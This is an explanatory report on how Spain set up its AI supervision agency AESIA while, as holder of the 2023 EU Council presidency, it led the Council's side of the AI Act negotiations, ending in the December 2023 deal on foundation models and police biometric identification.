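# AESIA and Spain's 2023 EU Council presidency in the AI Act negotiations

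## Background: the draft AI Act, the Council presidency and Spain's AI policy before July 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments reached a political deal in December 2023, and the act entered into force in August 2024. In the second half of 2023, Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 member states amend and adopt EU laws, so it negotiated with the Parliament on their behalf.

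In the same half-year, the Spanish government approved the founding rules of the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), the first national agency in the EU with the sole task of supervising AI. One office in Madrid, under Secretary of State Carme Artigas, ran both the agency's creation and the AI Act negotiations. Spain was setting up an agency to enforce a law it was still negotiating, and its officials later presented the agency and a test programme for companies as an example for other countries.

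### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorts AI systems, mainly by what people use them for, into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Uses with unacceptable risk would be illegal. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a public summary of the proposal, includes the example of a talking toy that encourages children to do dangerous things. Software that scores exams is high-risk because a mark can decide who gets into a course or a profession. Chatbots are the usual example of limited risk, and their providers would have to do little more than make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters, like the vast majority of AI systems, are minimal-risk, and the proposal added no duties for that level.

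Most of the draft's obligations applied to high-risk systems. A company selling exam-scoring software, for example, would have to control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and records, inform its customers properly, make human oversight possible, and meet set standards for accuracy, robustness and security. It would also have to register the system in a public EU database and report serious incidents to the national authorities.

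National authorities would be mainly responsible for checking compliance with the draft Act. According to slides on governance in the files of the Council of the EU, each member state would name a national supervisory authority. This authority would be responsible for applying the law, coordinate any other national bodies involved, serve as the Commission's single contact point and represent the country on a European Artificial Intelligence Board. Unless the state had organisational reasons to split the roles, it would also act as notifying authority and market surveillance authority. As notifying authority, it would approve and monitor the bodies that certify high-risk systems. As market surveillance authority, it would inspect systems already on the market and act against those that broke the rules.

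The draft AI Act did not require governments to create a new agency. The Commission expected that states could build on existing arrangements, such as their market inspectorates, as long as the supervisors had enough technical expertise, staff and money. A data protection authority or a telecoms regulator could have taken the job, but Spain chose to create a separate body.

### What a presidency does in a trilogue

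The Parliament and the Council have equal power over a law of this kind, and it passes only when both adopt the same text. The Parliament appoints some of its members to lead its work on each law. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led its work on the AI Act throughout. The Council's negotiators change every six months, when its presidency passes to another member state. That state's ministers and diplomats chair the meetings, redraft the text and negotiate with the Parliament.

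Five Council presidencies had worked on the AI Act before Spain's. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which put the governments' common position before ministers, covers the first four. Portugal opened the discussion in spring 2021, Slovenia redrafted the first seven articles, France redrafted the rest, and Czechia produced several more versions of the whole text. Sweden followed in the first half of 2023.

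A draft law passes through three levels of the Council. National experts examine it in a working party, which for the AI Act was the one on telecommunications. The member states' ambassadors to the EU, meeting as the Permanent Representatives Committee, take up what the experts could not resolve, and ministers give formal approval. The ambassadors cleared the Czech presidency's text unanimously on 18 November 2022. Ministers approved it on 6 December as a "general approach", the Council's term for this kind of negotiating mandate (Council of the EU, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022*, 2022). The mandate sets the limits within which the presidency may negotiate.

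The Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate in closed meetings called trilogues. Between these meetings, officials work through a four-column table that sets out the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's version, the Council's version and a draft agreement. They mark a row green once they have provisionally agreed on it and red when it needs a political decision at a higher level.

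The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish presidency sent to the ambassadors on 25 September 2023, illustrates how a concession comes about. The Council's mandate exempted micro and small enterprises from the high-risk list where their systems scored people's creditworthiness or priced life and health insurance. The presidency wanted to drop this exemption to help reach agreement with the Parliament, but had no authority to do so alone. After consulting the working party, it put the change to the ambassadors, arguing that the harm to a person's rights would not depend on the company's size, and asked each delegation whether it had "flexibility". It needed a revised mandate before the trilogue of 2 and 3 October.

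The presidency still has influence. It writes the compromise wording, has a large say in the order of topics, and judges how much the other governments will concede. By convention, it should act as an honest broker and set aside its national preferences, so Spanish officials in the negotiations represented the other governments as much as their own. A trilogue deal is also provisional. The governments still have to approve it by a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so they can reject the deal if the presidency concedes too much.

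### The state of the file on 1 July 2023

When Spain took over the Council presidency, negotiations on the AI Act had formally opened, but substantive talks had not begun. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The first trilogue took place later that day, under Sweden's presidency. The three institutions listed their priorities and told their technical staff to start work on the whole text. The first trilogue under Spain's presidency was due on 18 July, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2023).

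The two positions shared a basic design, including the risk levels, but differed on what to ban, above all in policing, and on who should oversee the law.

| Question | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public places | Ban for police, with exceptions for certain law-enforcement aims | Ban without exceptions |
| Emotion recognition | Users must inform the people exposed to it | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education |
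| Crime prediction | Crime analytics no longer on the high-risk list | Ban on predictive policing |
| General-purpose AI models | Details left to a later act | Duties in the law itself |
| National oversight | One or several authorities, as each state prefers | A national supervisory authority, with an EU AI Office to coordinate |

Timing probably explains part of the gap on general-purpose models, since the ambassadors approved the Council's text twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

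The disagreement over national oversight attracted far less attention than the one over police cameras, but it was directly relevant to Spain's plans at home. The Commission and the Parliament wanted one lead supervisor per country. The Council's version of the article on national authorities dropped that requirement. Each state would name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, and could give the work to one body or to several. Other articles assigned large areas to other bodies by default. Financial supervisors would oversee AI in banks and insurers. AI in policing, migration and the courts would be overseen either by data protection authorities or by the bodies that already supervised those services.

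A dedicated agency could work under either the Parliament's or the Council's text, but only the Parliament's guaranteed that it would lead national enforcement. As presidency, Spain had to defend the Council's text. On this point, the final law is close to the Council's version. According to the European Commission's *Article 70*, an annotated version of the provision in force, each member state appoints at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, and a market surveillance authority serves as the single contact point.

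Spain began by asking the other governments where they could compromise. It circulated a paper with options on the definition of AI, the classification and list of high-risk uses, and the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter 33*. The working party was to discuss the governments' positions on 5 July. One option was to move closer to the Parliament's definition of AI, which used the OECD's wording, while the Council had kept only parts of that wording, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*.

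Engler (2023), in *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*, described an "expedited timeline" in which the Commission was pushing to finish by the end of 2023, so that the Parliament could vote before the politics of the 2024 European elections interfered. Those elections were to run from 6 to 9 June 2024, and the Parliament would hold its last sitting before them in late April. After any deal, lawyers and translators would need weeks to prepare the final text in 24 languages. Publyon, a public affairs consultancy, expected Spain to try to close several important files before the election season. Belgium would hold the next presidency, followed by Hungary. If the talks ran on into spring, Belgium would have very little time to finish them, and if they failed altogether, a newly elected Parliament would take over the file.

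Spanish Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez had called a general election for 23 July, three weeks into the presidency and five days after the trilogue. The government said the vote would not disrupt its work in Brussels. A July note from the law firm Linklaters, *Spanish EU presidency and the AI Act*, left open whether Spain could finish the negotiations by the end of the year.

### Carme Artigas and Spain's reasons

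The Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, which Sánchez's government created in January 2020 within the ministry for economic affairs, handled the AI Act for Spain. Artigas was its first secretary of state, a rank directly below minister in Spain. She had previously co-founded Synergic Partners, a data analytics company that the telecoms group Telefónica bought in 2015.

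Spain already had a record in AI policy when its turn in the rotating Council presidency came in July 2023. White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker Spain* lists a national AI strategy from November 2020 and a Charter of Digital Rights from July 2021. The strategy had a budget of 600 million euros and was part of Spain's plan for spending EU pandemic recovery money. Its main purpose was economic. It funded research, training and the use of AI in companies, and the government hoped it would raise the country's weak productivity. It also provided for an ethical and legal framework for trustworthy AI, which led to the plan for a supervisory agency. The Charter, which is not binding, includes a right not to be discriminated against by algorithms.

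Spain set out its aims for the presidency on 26 May 2023, five weeks before its term began, in the Council of the EU's *Work programme of the incoming Presidency* (2023). The Spanish delegation called AI "one of the main objectives" of the term in this note to the other governments. It cited the arrival of generative AI, which it said had become mainstream, could make businesses more efficient, and carried security and disinformation risks. Spain promised its best effort in the talks with the Parliament and a law that would protect fundamental rights without undermining innovation, according to Agence Europe's *Future Spanish Presidency of EU Council will focus its work*.

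That formula committed Spain to little, and civil society organisations and businesses were already lobbying it. On 17 May, 61 organisations had called for amendments to protect fundamental rights, signing a letter drafted by a group of Spanish associations (Statewatch, *Open letter to the Spanish Presidency of the Council*, 2023). Executives from 160 companies warned in a separate letter, which Linklaters mentions, that the law could damage innovation. Adigital, a Spanish digital industry association, held workshops with officials and companies in May and June, then argued against rigid rules and "disproportionate responsibilities" for young firms in *Key policies for digitalization during the Spanish Presidency* (2023).

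On 1 June, Artigas argued that businesses should follow the AI Act voluntarily during the two years before enforcement began, with the help of clear guidelines based on the law (Wallace, 2023, *Early AI Act compliance would help businesses make adjusting pain-free*). She said small companies could then avoid the "painful process" they had gone through in the first years of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

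The proposal depended on a quick deal in Brussels, because nobody could write reliable guidelines for a text that was still changing. It also needed companies willing to try out the requirements early and a public body that could take over the results. Spain was seeking the companies through a regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised test programme.

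## How Spain created AESIA before the law it was to enforce

AESIA was the public body that would take over the sandbox's results. Its legal history began eighteen months before the Council presidency, and it existed in law from September 2023. It did not open until June 2024, after the presidency had ended and Artigas had left office.

### The legal steps

In Spain, a new state agency needs an act of parliament to create it and a cabinet statute to set out its powers and organisation. Parliament took the first step in the 2022 budget, Law 22/2021 of 28 December 2021, which authorised the government to propose a law creating an AI supervision agency with its own legal personality, assets and administrative powers. The budget also included 5 million euros for the agency's launch, according to the Spanish trade news site esmartcity.es (2022).

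The government chose a city for AESIA before the law providing for the agency's creation was in place. It opened a contest for the agency's seat in September 2022, hoping to make Spain the first EU country with such a body. On 5 December, on the unanimous advice of a consultative commission, it chose A Coruña, in Galicia, from 16 candidates (esmartcity.es, 2022). The law, Law 28/2022 on start-up companies, followed on 21 December.

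On 13 June 2023, the day before the first trilogue, the cabinet put AESIA's draft statute on an urgent procedure. It approved the statute as Royal Decree 729/2023 on 22 August, between the trilogues scheduled for July and October. The official gazette published the decree on 2 September and it took effect the next day, according to the finance ministry's record, *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2023).

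The general election of 23 July fell in the middle of this process, and Sánchez's ministers stayed on as a caretaker government until November. Spanish law limits a caretaker government to routine business unless urgency or the general interest justifies more, and bars it from sending bills to parliament. Parliament had already passed both laws AESIA needed, so the cabinet could finish the work by decree. If the start-up law had been delayed until the summer of 2023, the agency would probably have had to wait for the next government.

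The preamble in BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), the official gazette's text of the statute, gives only one reason for urgency, which is to prepare for the duties the AI Act would bring. The election may also help explain the hurry, since Sánchez had called it two weeks before the cabinet chose the urgent procedure.

### Powers that depended on a draft

The preamble bases AESIA's creation on the proposed AI Act's obligation for each member state to select a national supervisory authority. In August 2023 the AI Act was still a draft, so no state had that obligation. The preamble also follows the Commission's model of a single lead authority, which was missing from the Council text that Spain was defending in Brussels.

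The agency could have survived if the talks had failed, because it had a basis in two Spanish laws and fulfilled part of Spain's plan for spending EU recovery money. But without an AI Act, it would have had almost nothing to enforce against companies.

AESIA could do much of the work listed in the statute without an EU law. It could set up test programmes, design a voluntary certificate for companies, study the social effects of AI and run training. It could also write practical guides, award prizes to certified companies and advise courts that asked for technical help. Until the AI Act applied, quality seals would allow a form of voluntary supervision.

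AESIA could not carry out inspections or impose fines at first. Article 4 of its statute gives it whatever powers of inspection and punishment EU law assigns to it, and EU law had not yet assigned any for AI systems as such. Until the new rules came into force, AESIA could issue only non-binding opinions on systems used by private companies. The health ministry, the medicines agency and the labour inspectorate kept their existing powers over AI in their own fields.

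AESIA had more power over public bodies. Article 26 lets it examine their AI systems on its own initiative and issue binding reports on whether a system may start or continue. The article does not make these powers conditional on EU law, so on paper AESIA could have stopped a ministry's algorithm in autumn 2023. But it would have needed staff to do so, and its president was a senior official in the government it would be checking.

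### A president from the ministry

Under Article 12, the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence is also president of AESIA. Artigas therefore became its president when the statute took effect, while she was leading the Council's side of the AI Act negotiations. The president calls the governing council's meetings, casts its tie-breaking vote, signs agreements, issues directives and proposes the director, who reports to the president.

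The governing council has nine seats:

| Seat | Number |
|---|---|
| President (the Secretary of State) | 1 |
| Director of AESIA | 1 |
| Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation | 4 |
| Ministry of Finance | 1 |
| Ministry of Industry | 1 |
| AI expert, proposed jointly by two government advisory bodies | 1 |

The minister for economic affairs and digital transformation appoints all the council's members except the president. The council decides by majority, so the ministry controls it with five of the nine votes, even without the director.

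Officials said in 2023 that they had considered an independent administrative authority before settling on a state agency. Their published reasons are mostly about management. An annex to AESIA's initial action plan, *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (revised August 2024), compares a state agency with a public business entity, a state-owned company and a ministry using relaxed rules for recovery funds, but not with an independent authority.

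Both a state-owned company and a public business entity would have had to earn most of their income in the market, and the company would also have needed a specific law to exercise administrative powers. A state agency could rely on public funding, draw up its own list of posts and carry over some unspent funds. The plan cites the EU's tight deadlines for spending recovery money as one of the main reasons for choosing an agency. Those deadlines are a sensible reason for a body that runs programmes, but they have little to do with whether a regulator can act against the government's wishes.

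*What to expect from Europe's first AI oversight agency*, a February 2023 article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, reported that Spain had promised "an entity independent from the government". AESIA's statute provides for "technical independence", based on the staff's training and professionalism. It also requires the director to run the agency within the ministry's guidelines.

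Article 70 of the final AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". This is weaker than the GDPR, which forbids data protection authorities to take instructions from anyone. A ministry-run agency can probably meet the AI Act's wording if the ministry stays out of individual cases. The statute offers little protection if the ministry intervenes, and it could be tempted to, because the Secretariat of State also funds and promotes AI companies that AESIA might have to investigate.

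The action plan proposed a five-year term for the director, whereas the 2023 statute's article on the director sets no fixed term. It also proposed adding five ministries to the council, for a total of 14 seats, which would end the digital ministry's majority. But according to esmartcity.es (2025), the council still had six ministry representatives and one AI expert in February 2025, which matches the 2023 statute. In December 2025 the council appointed a new director, again on its president's proposal (BOE, 2026).

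### Money, staff and outside influence

Critics objected to the agency's design before the cabinet approved the statute. According to AlgorithmWatch, Artigas's department and other ministries disagreed most about the budget. Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, a legal adviser in her office, said they intended to raise the initial budget of 5 million euros before the launch, if the finance ministry agreed. He also suggested that the agency might keep the fines it imposed, which would have given it a financial interest in punishing companies.

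The action plan does not include the increase. It estimates 2,508,181 euros for staff in 2024 and 2,491,819 euros for everything else, a total of exactly 5 million. For 2023, it forecasts spending of only about 1.45 million of the 5 million available.

The government planned for about 40 staff, all public officials with technical, administrative or legal backgrounds. Judith Membrives, a digital rights activist, asked how these officials could observe AI's effects on society without colleagues from the humanities or social sciences. Ruiz de Toledo did not rule out bringing in outside professionals, but said it would be hard to justify in a public body of this kind. The action plan later set the total at 41. In its cost table, only 15 of these posts, including two secretaries, are in the two units responsible for testing, certification and supervision.

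Artigas hoped that software could do much of the monitoring. The government commissioned a web tool that both companies and the agency could use to analyse the code and data of high-risk systems. Amparo Alonso Betanzos, an AI researcher on the government's advisory board, thought such a tool could check a system's data and variables but would struggle to assess how people interact with the system.

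Outside firms were also helping to design the agency. The consultancy Deloitte and OdiseIA, a Spanish AI association, drafted guides to the AI Act's requirements. A tender published in December 2022 was for a contractor to revise the guides, define AESIA's internal processes and work out which kinds of professionals it needed. David Cabo, co-director of the transparency foundation Civio, warned that the knowledge would stay with the contractors when the agency needed it to supervise others. Miguel Valle del Olmo, a ministry official, told AlgorithmWatch that external companies and Artigas's team would share the work on a planned laboratory to observe AI risks, then hand the results to AESIA. This only partly answers Cabo's objection, because the agency would receive the results without the people who produced them.

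Civil society groups had less access. In a public letter in September 2022, more than fifty organisations asked to take part in designing the agency. Artigas and her team met several of their representatives a few weeks later. Participants told AlgorithmWatch that she had dismissed the idea of including them, and four months after the meeting the government had not contacted them again.

The statute gave these groups no seat on the governing council. One of AESIA's departments is supposed to develop ways of listening to associations and foundations, but only after the agency has been designed. The only seat for someone from outside the administration went to Nuria Oliver, an AI researcher who directs a foundation in Alicante. She works on responsible AI, so the critics' concerns were familiar to her, but two government advisory bodies had selected her and she did not represent the organisations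 that had signed the letter.

### The missed deadline

Artigas's team had hoped to have the agency running by the autumn of 2023. The statute gave the governing council until 3 December, three months after the statute entered into force, to hold its first session, at which it was to name the director. Neither the agency nor the AI Act followed the sequence Spain had planned.

| Date | AESIA | AI Act and presidency |
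|---|---|---|
| 13–14 June 2023 | Cabinet puts the statute on an urgent procedure | Parliament adopts its position; first trilogue |
| 1 July | Statute still in preparation | Spain takes over the Council presidency |
| 22 August | Cabinet approves the statute | Negotiations continue |
| 3 September | Statute takes effect | Negotiations continue |
| 3 December | Deadline for the governing council | Negotiations continue |
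| Later in December | Council members named; Artigas leaves office | Political deal; Spain's presidency ends |
| June 2024 | Director appointed; agency launched | Act not yet in force |
| August 2024 | Revised action plan | Act enters into force |

The change of government in November probably contributed to the delay, because it abolished the ministry that AESIA belonged to and whose minister was to appoint the council. A decree of 5 December, two days after the deadline, set out the structure of the new Ministry of Digital Transformation, according to BOE's *Resolución de 14 de diciembre de 2023, de la Subsecretaría* (2023).

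On 13 December, esmartcity.es reported the names of the council members, with Artigas as president and Ruiz de Toledo among the ministry's representatives. The council was to meet in the following weeks to decide how to select a director, and candidates could then apply. This was slower than appointing a director at the first session would have been, but it opened the post to competition, and 106 people applied (esmartcity.es, 2024).

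Artigas left office on 27 December 2023, four days before Spain's Council presidency ended, as BOE's *Real Decreto 1223/2023, de 27 de diciembre* (2023) records. Her departure also ended her presidency of AESIA, which had lasted less than four months. María Teresa Ledo took over both roles after the cabinet named her Secretary of State on 9 January 2024, according to BOE's *Real Decreto 40/2024, de 9 de enero* (2024).

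The council appointed Ignasi Belda as director on 12 June 2024, on Ledo's proposal (BOE, *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024*, 2024). The appointment came more than six months after the deadline. The government presented the agency in A Coruña a week later.

AESIA almost certainly had no staff of its own during the presidency. The action plan provided for 23 people in 2023, but at the launch the government was still preparing to recruit the agency's senior managers. The government would then approve the staffing structure and start selecting civil servants and other employees, according to *Escrivá* (2024), a press release from La Moncloa, the prime minister's office.

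The agency's headquarters was also delayed. Under the statute, the city was expected to hand over the building, La Terraza, in August 2023, but the agreement came only in June 2024. Staff began working on site in A Coruña in February 2025, in temporary premises because La Terraza still needed building work, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *La AESIA comienza su actividad presencial en la ciudad de A Coruña* (2025).

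## How the Spanish presidency reached the December 2023 deal

While AESIA waited for its governing council, Spanish officials were negotiating the law it was supposed to enforce. They took the easier parts first, which left the two hardest disputes for the last month of Spain's term.

### The autumn trilogues

At the second trilogue, on 18 July, the negotiators settled some uncontroversial provisions and most of the chapter on support for innovation, which covers regulatory sandboxes. In Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October they approved the requirements for high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act*. The presidency had also hoped to settle the law's scope, the list of high-risk uses and the method for classifying systems as high-risk. In a Council of the EU note of 17 October, it told the ambassadors that talks on those topics had been inconclusive.

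The fourth trilogue, on 24 October, went better. The two sides agreed on how to classify high-risk systems and on a general direction for the most capable foundation models, according to *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023), a notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The two sides hardly discussed bans or policing. The next trilogue was on 6 December, less than four weeks before Spain's term ended.

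### The dispute over general-purpose models

The governments' 2022 mandate left the rules for general-purpose AI to a later Commission act, while the Parliament wanted duties in the law itself. In its October note, the presidency moved towards the Parliament's position by proposing tiered duties. Providers of all foundation models would have to respect copyright holders' opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of "very capable" models would also have to assess and reduce risks, let outside testers look for weaknesses and accept checks by independent auditors.

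Nobody could reliably measure a model's capabilities in advance, so the presidency suggested using a threshold for the amount of computation used in training as a substitute. A provider whose model exceeded the threshold could still try to show that the model did not belong in the stricter tier.

At a technical meeting on Friday 10 November, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked the presidency to withdraw the plan over concerns that it would hold back European start-ups such as France's Mistral, according to IAPP (2023). The Parliament's representatives walked out together because the presidency had no clear negotiating mandate, as the German news service Table.Media reported in *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said in an interview days later that he would have put the law's chances that Friday at 10% at most (IAPP, *After unexpected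 roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

Italy joined France and Germany in a paper of 18 November, which argued that the risks lay in the uses of AI rather than in the models. The three governments wanted model providers to follow a code of conduct and publish technical information, including the results of bias studies. A European body could draw up guidelines, but companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

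Together the three countries had about 47% of the EU's population. A blocking minority needs at least four governments representing more than 35% of that population, so the three needed only one ally. Table.Media concluded on 21 November that binding rules for foundation models would not get a qualified majority in the Council.

Another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress. The Parliament was willing to accept a code of conduct if the law also contained basic duties for all models and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for the riskiest ones. The presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

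The presidency went further in the text it sent to the ambassadors the next day, a Council of the EU note of 28 November. It proposed legal duties for all general-purpose models and additional duties for models with "systemic risk". Companies could show that they complied by following a code of practice approved by the Commission or by other adequate means. The presidency may have taken a harder line with the Parliament because it did not yet have a mandate to offer more.

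The ambassadors approved the revised mandate on 1 December. Four days later, Artigas told ministers that the mandate was "sufficiently concrete but also broad", according to Table.Media's *Trilogue on the AI Act* (2023). Some governments still doubted that the next trilogue would be the last, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement* noted.

The fifth trilogue opened at 3 pm on 6 December and ran for 22 hours before the negotiators paused. At one point the Council's website wrongly announced that they had reached an agreement. By early afternoon on 7 December, they had provisionally agreed on rules for AI models, but not on the use of AI in policing.

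| Question | France, Germany and Italy, 18 November | Presidency, 28 November | Deal, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | Code of conduct, with published technical information | Documentation, model evaluation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| Stricter tier | None | More than 10^26 operations in training, or at least 10,000 business users | More than 10^25 operations in training |
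| Extra duties in that tier | None | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | The same, plus model evaluation, adversarial testing and energy reporting |
| Role of codes | Replace legal duties | Help prove compliance | Help prove compliance until EU standards exist |
| Sanctions | Only after repeated breaches | Fines, possibly delayed by a year | Fines |

Accounts differ on whose approach won. An Agence Europe reporter wrote after the deal that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. During the talks, in *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, the same reporter had described the provisional agreement on models as close to a Commission compromise between Spain's tiers and the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted. The European Parliament credited its own negotiators with securing the stricter duties for high-impact models. In *Statement by Commissioner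 Breton* (2023), Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, presented the two tiers as a joint result, carefully adjusted to avoid an excessive burden on companies.

The drafts suggest that both of Agence Europe's accounts are partly right. The ambassadors had already seen the two tiers, the computing threshold and the codes in the note of 28 November. During the trilogue, the negotiators made adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and energy reporting compulsory for the stricter tier. They also cut its computing threshold to a tenth, so that models trained with less computation would fall under the stricter rules. But they limited the duty to evaluate models, which the presidency had proposed for all of them, to that tier. France, Germany and Italy got their codes, but not the exemption from binding rules that they had wanted.

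### The dispute over police use of biometric identification

The Parliament wanted a total ban on live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places. The Council wanted to allow it for threats to critical infrastructure and for investigating any offence with a sentence of at least five years, among other purposes. The Council also excluded border areas from the definition of public places, according to Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*.

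In October, the presidency offered the Parliament narrower exceptions in return for fewer bans elsewhere. The exceptions would let police search for victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and look for suspects of 16 serious crimes, rather than the 32 the Commission had proposed. The presidency also suggested safeguards, including a judge's approval for each use, notification of the national market surveillance authority and regular reports to an EU body.

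The Parliament would have to give up some of the other bans it wanted, and the law would treat those uses as high-risk instead. For emotion recognition, the presidency suggested either a ban on specific uses in policing, border control, workplaces and education, or one limited to workplaces and education.

According to *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023), by the time the trilogue paused on 7 December, the Parliament was under pressure to accept the Council's position almost in full. The Council also wanted to let police use biometric data to profile people by race, politics or religion where there was a link to a specific threat. Before the session, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said he could accept some exceptions with independent supervision, "so that the state does not control itself". Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now called the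 proposed package "an absolute disgrace", IAPP reported.

The negotiators resumed at 9 am on 8 December and reached a deal shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of talks in total. The deal allowed police to use live identification to search for victims of the crimes in the October offer, to prevent a specific and present terrorist threat, or to find suspects of listed crimes. The governments also obtained an exemption for military AI, including when contractors use it, and an emergency procedure that lets police deploy a high-risk tool before it has passed its conformity assessment.

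The Parliament won bans on the untargeted scraping of facial images, on emotion recognition in workplaces and education, and on biometric systems that categorise people by sensitive characteristics such as religion. It failed to extend the emotion recognition ban to police and border guards.

Agence Europe called the outcome a victory for the Council. It was one compared with the Parliament's position, but it also resembled the presidency's October offer, and its exceptions were narrower than those in the Council's 2022 mandate. In a statement reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2023), Axel Voss, who had negotiated for the centre-right EPP group, listed keeping outright bans to a minimum among the group's successes.

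The Parliament's and the Council's first public accounts of the deal differed on predictive policing. The Parliament's initial press release, which IEU Monitoring also reproduced, listed it among the bans without qualification. The later version on the Parliament's website leaves it out. The Council's press release of 9 December 2023 mentioned a ban on "some cases of predictive policing for individuals". Negotiators had reached a political agreement before the text was finished, and technical work on the details continued for weeks.

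This gave the presidency's drafters some influence after the deal. In January 2024, Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP who had worked on the law, complained that the Spanish presidency had departed from the agreement on crucial points in the final text. She objected most strongly to the wording on biometric recognition in public, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024).

The final act partly supports her complaint. The Parliament had announced that police could use biometric identification on recorded footage only to search for a person convicted or suspected of a "serious crime". Article 26 of the act refers to a "criminal offence", without requiring it to be serious. The Parliament had also said that live identification would require prior judicial authorisation, but Article 5 also allows an independent administrative authority to give approval. In urgent cases police can start without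 approval, but must request it within 24 hours.

### What the deal did to national enforcement

The Commission and the Parliament wanted one national supervisory authority per country, while the Council's mandate required at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. In its note of 28 November, the presidency told the ambassadors that it intended to keep the Council's wording. It asked only whether they could accept one market surveillance authority as the single contact point for the EU.

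Article 70 of the final act contains both the Council's minimum and the single contact point. In late November, a paragraph in the note's annex still used the older term, requiring "the national supervisory authority" to report to the Commission. The drafters had probably copied the surrounding article from the original proposal.

The change removed the obligation that AESIA's statute had cited as the reason for creating the agency. Spain could still give AESIA the leading role, but the AI Act did not require any country to have a lead supervisor of this kind, and other governments used that freedom. An early comparison of 14 national systems in *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that market surveillance was fragmented and that states relied more on existing institutions than on new ones.

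The negotiations gave national authorities some additional work. Under the Council's mandate, a company could test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox if the authority did not object within 30 days. In October, the presidency proposed requiring the authority's approval, which would be automatic if the authority did not respond within 45 days. The final act kept the approval requirement but shortened the period to 30 days. The deal also lets people complain to a market surveillance authority about breaches of the act.

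Supervision of general-purpose models went to the AI Office, a new body within the Commission. In October, the presidency argued that these models were so complex and capable that the expertise needed to supervise them should be in one place. Housing the office in the Commission would also avoid the cost of a separate institution. The November text gave the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise model providers. The Commission could demand documents, evaluate models and, in serious cases, require a company to withdraw a model.

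The practical case for central supervision was strong because the same model can reach customers in all 27 EU countries, and few national authorities could have hired enough specialists to examine it. France, Germany and Italy had also asked for a European body, but with much weaker powers.

AESIA could therefore become responsible for a recruitment tool that a Spanish company had built on another firm's general-purpose model, but not for the model itself. Under the November text, a market surveillance authority that needed help with its own work could ask the Commission to use its powers over the model's provider, but could not use those powers itself.

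There is no evidence that AESIA influenced these provisions. The presidency did not mention the agency in its November note on governance, nor did the Council in its press release on the deal. The timing also makes direct influence unlikely. Negotiators settled most of the sandbox chapter on 18 July, five weeks before the cabinet approved AESIA's statute, and the agency still had no director when they reached the final deal. The officials creating AESIA belonged to the same department and may have drawn on that work in Brussels. But on the main question of national oversight, Spain defended wording that gave the agency less than its statute assumed.

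### How much of the result was due to Spain

Artigas travelled to Brussels to lead the Council's negotiating team, according to En Segundos (2023). In the Council's press release, she called the deal "a historical achievement" that kept "an extremely delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights. Benifei credited the Parliament's resilience, while Breton emphasised four years of consultation and democratic work. All three had reasons to praise the result, so their statements are weak evidence of who brought it about.

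The presidency's notes show that Spanish officials proposed a tiered system for AI models before the November crisis, kept its basic structure afterwards and obtained a mandate that France, Germany and Italy could accept. They also persuaded the other governments to accept narrower exceptions on biometric identification than those in the 2022 mandate. Spain thus completed the main tasks of a presidency in a short time.

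Spain also contributed to the November crisis. It had discussed the tiered plan with the Parliament based on the governments' early feedback, intending to seek a formal mandate later. When France and Germany objected, Spain had no mandate and so could make no firm offer. The Commission then helped find the compromise, and the approaching European elections put pressure on everyone to finish.

The notes also make it hard to separate Artigas's contribution from that of the diplomats and officials who wrote them. She was the Council's chief negotiator and public face, and during the final session she had to judge how far the governments would compromise. The governments later approved the deal, which suggests that she judged this well.

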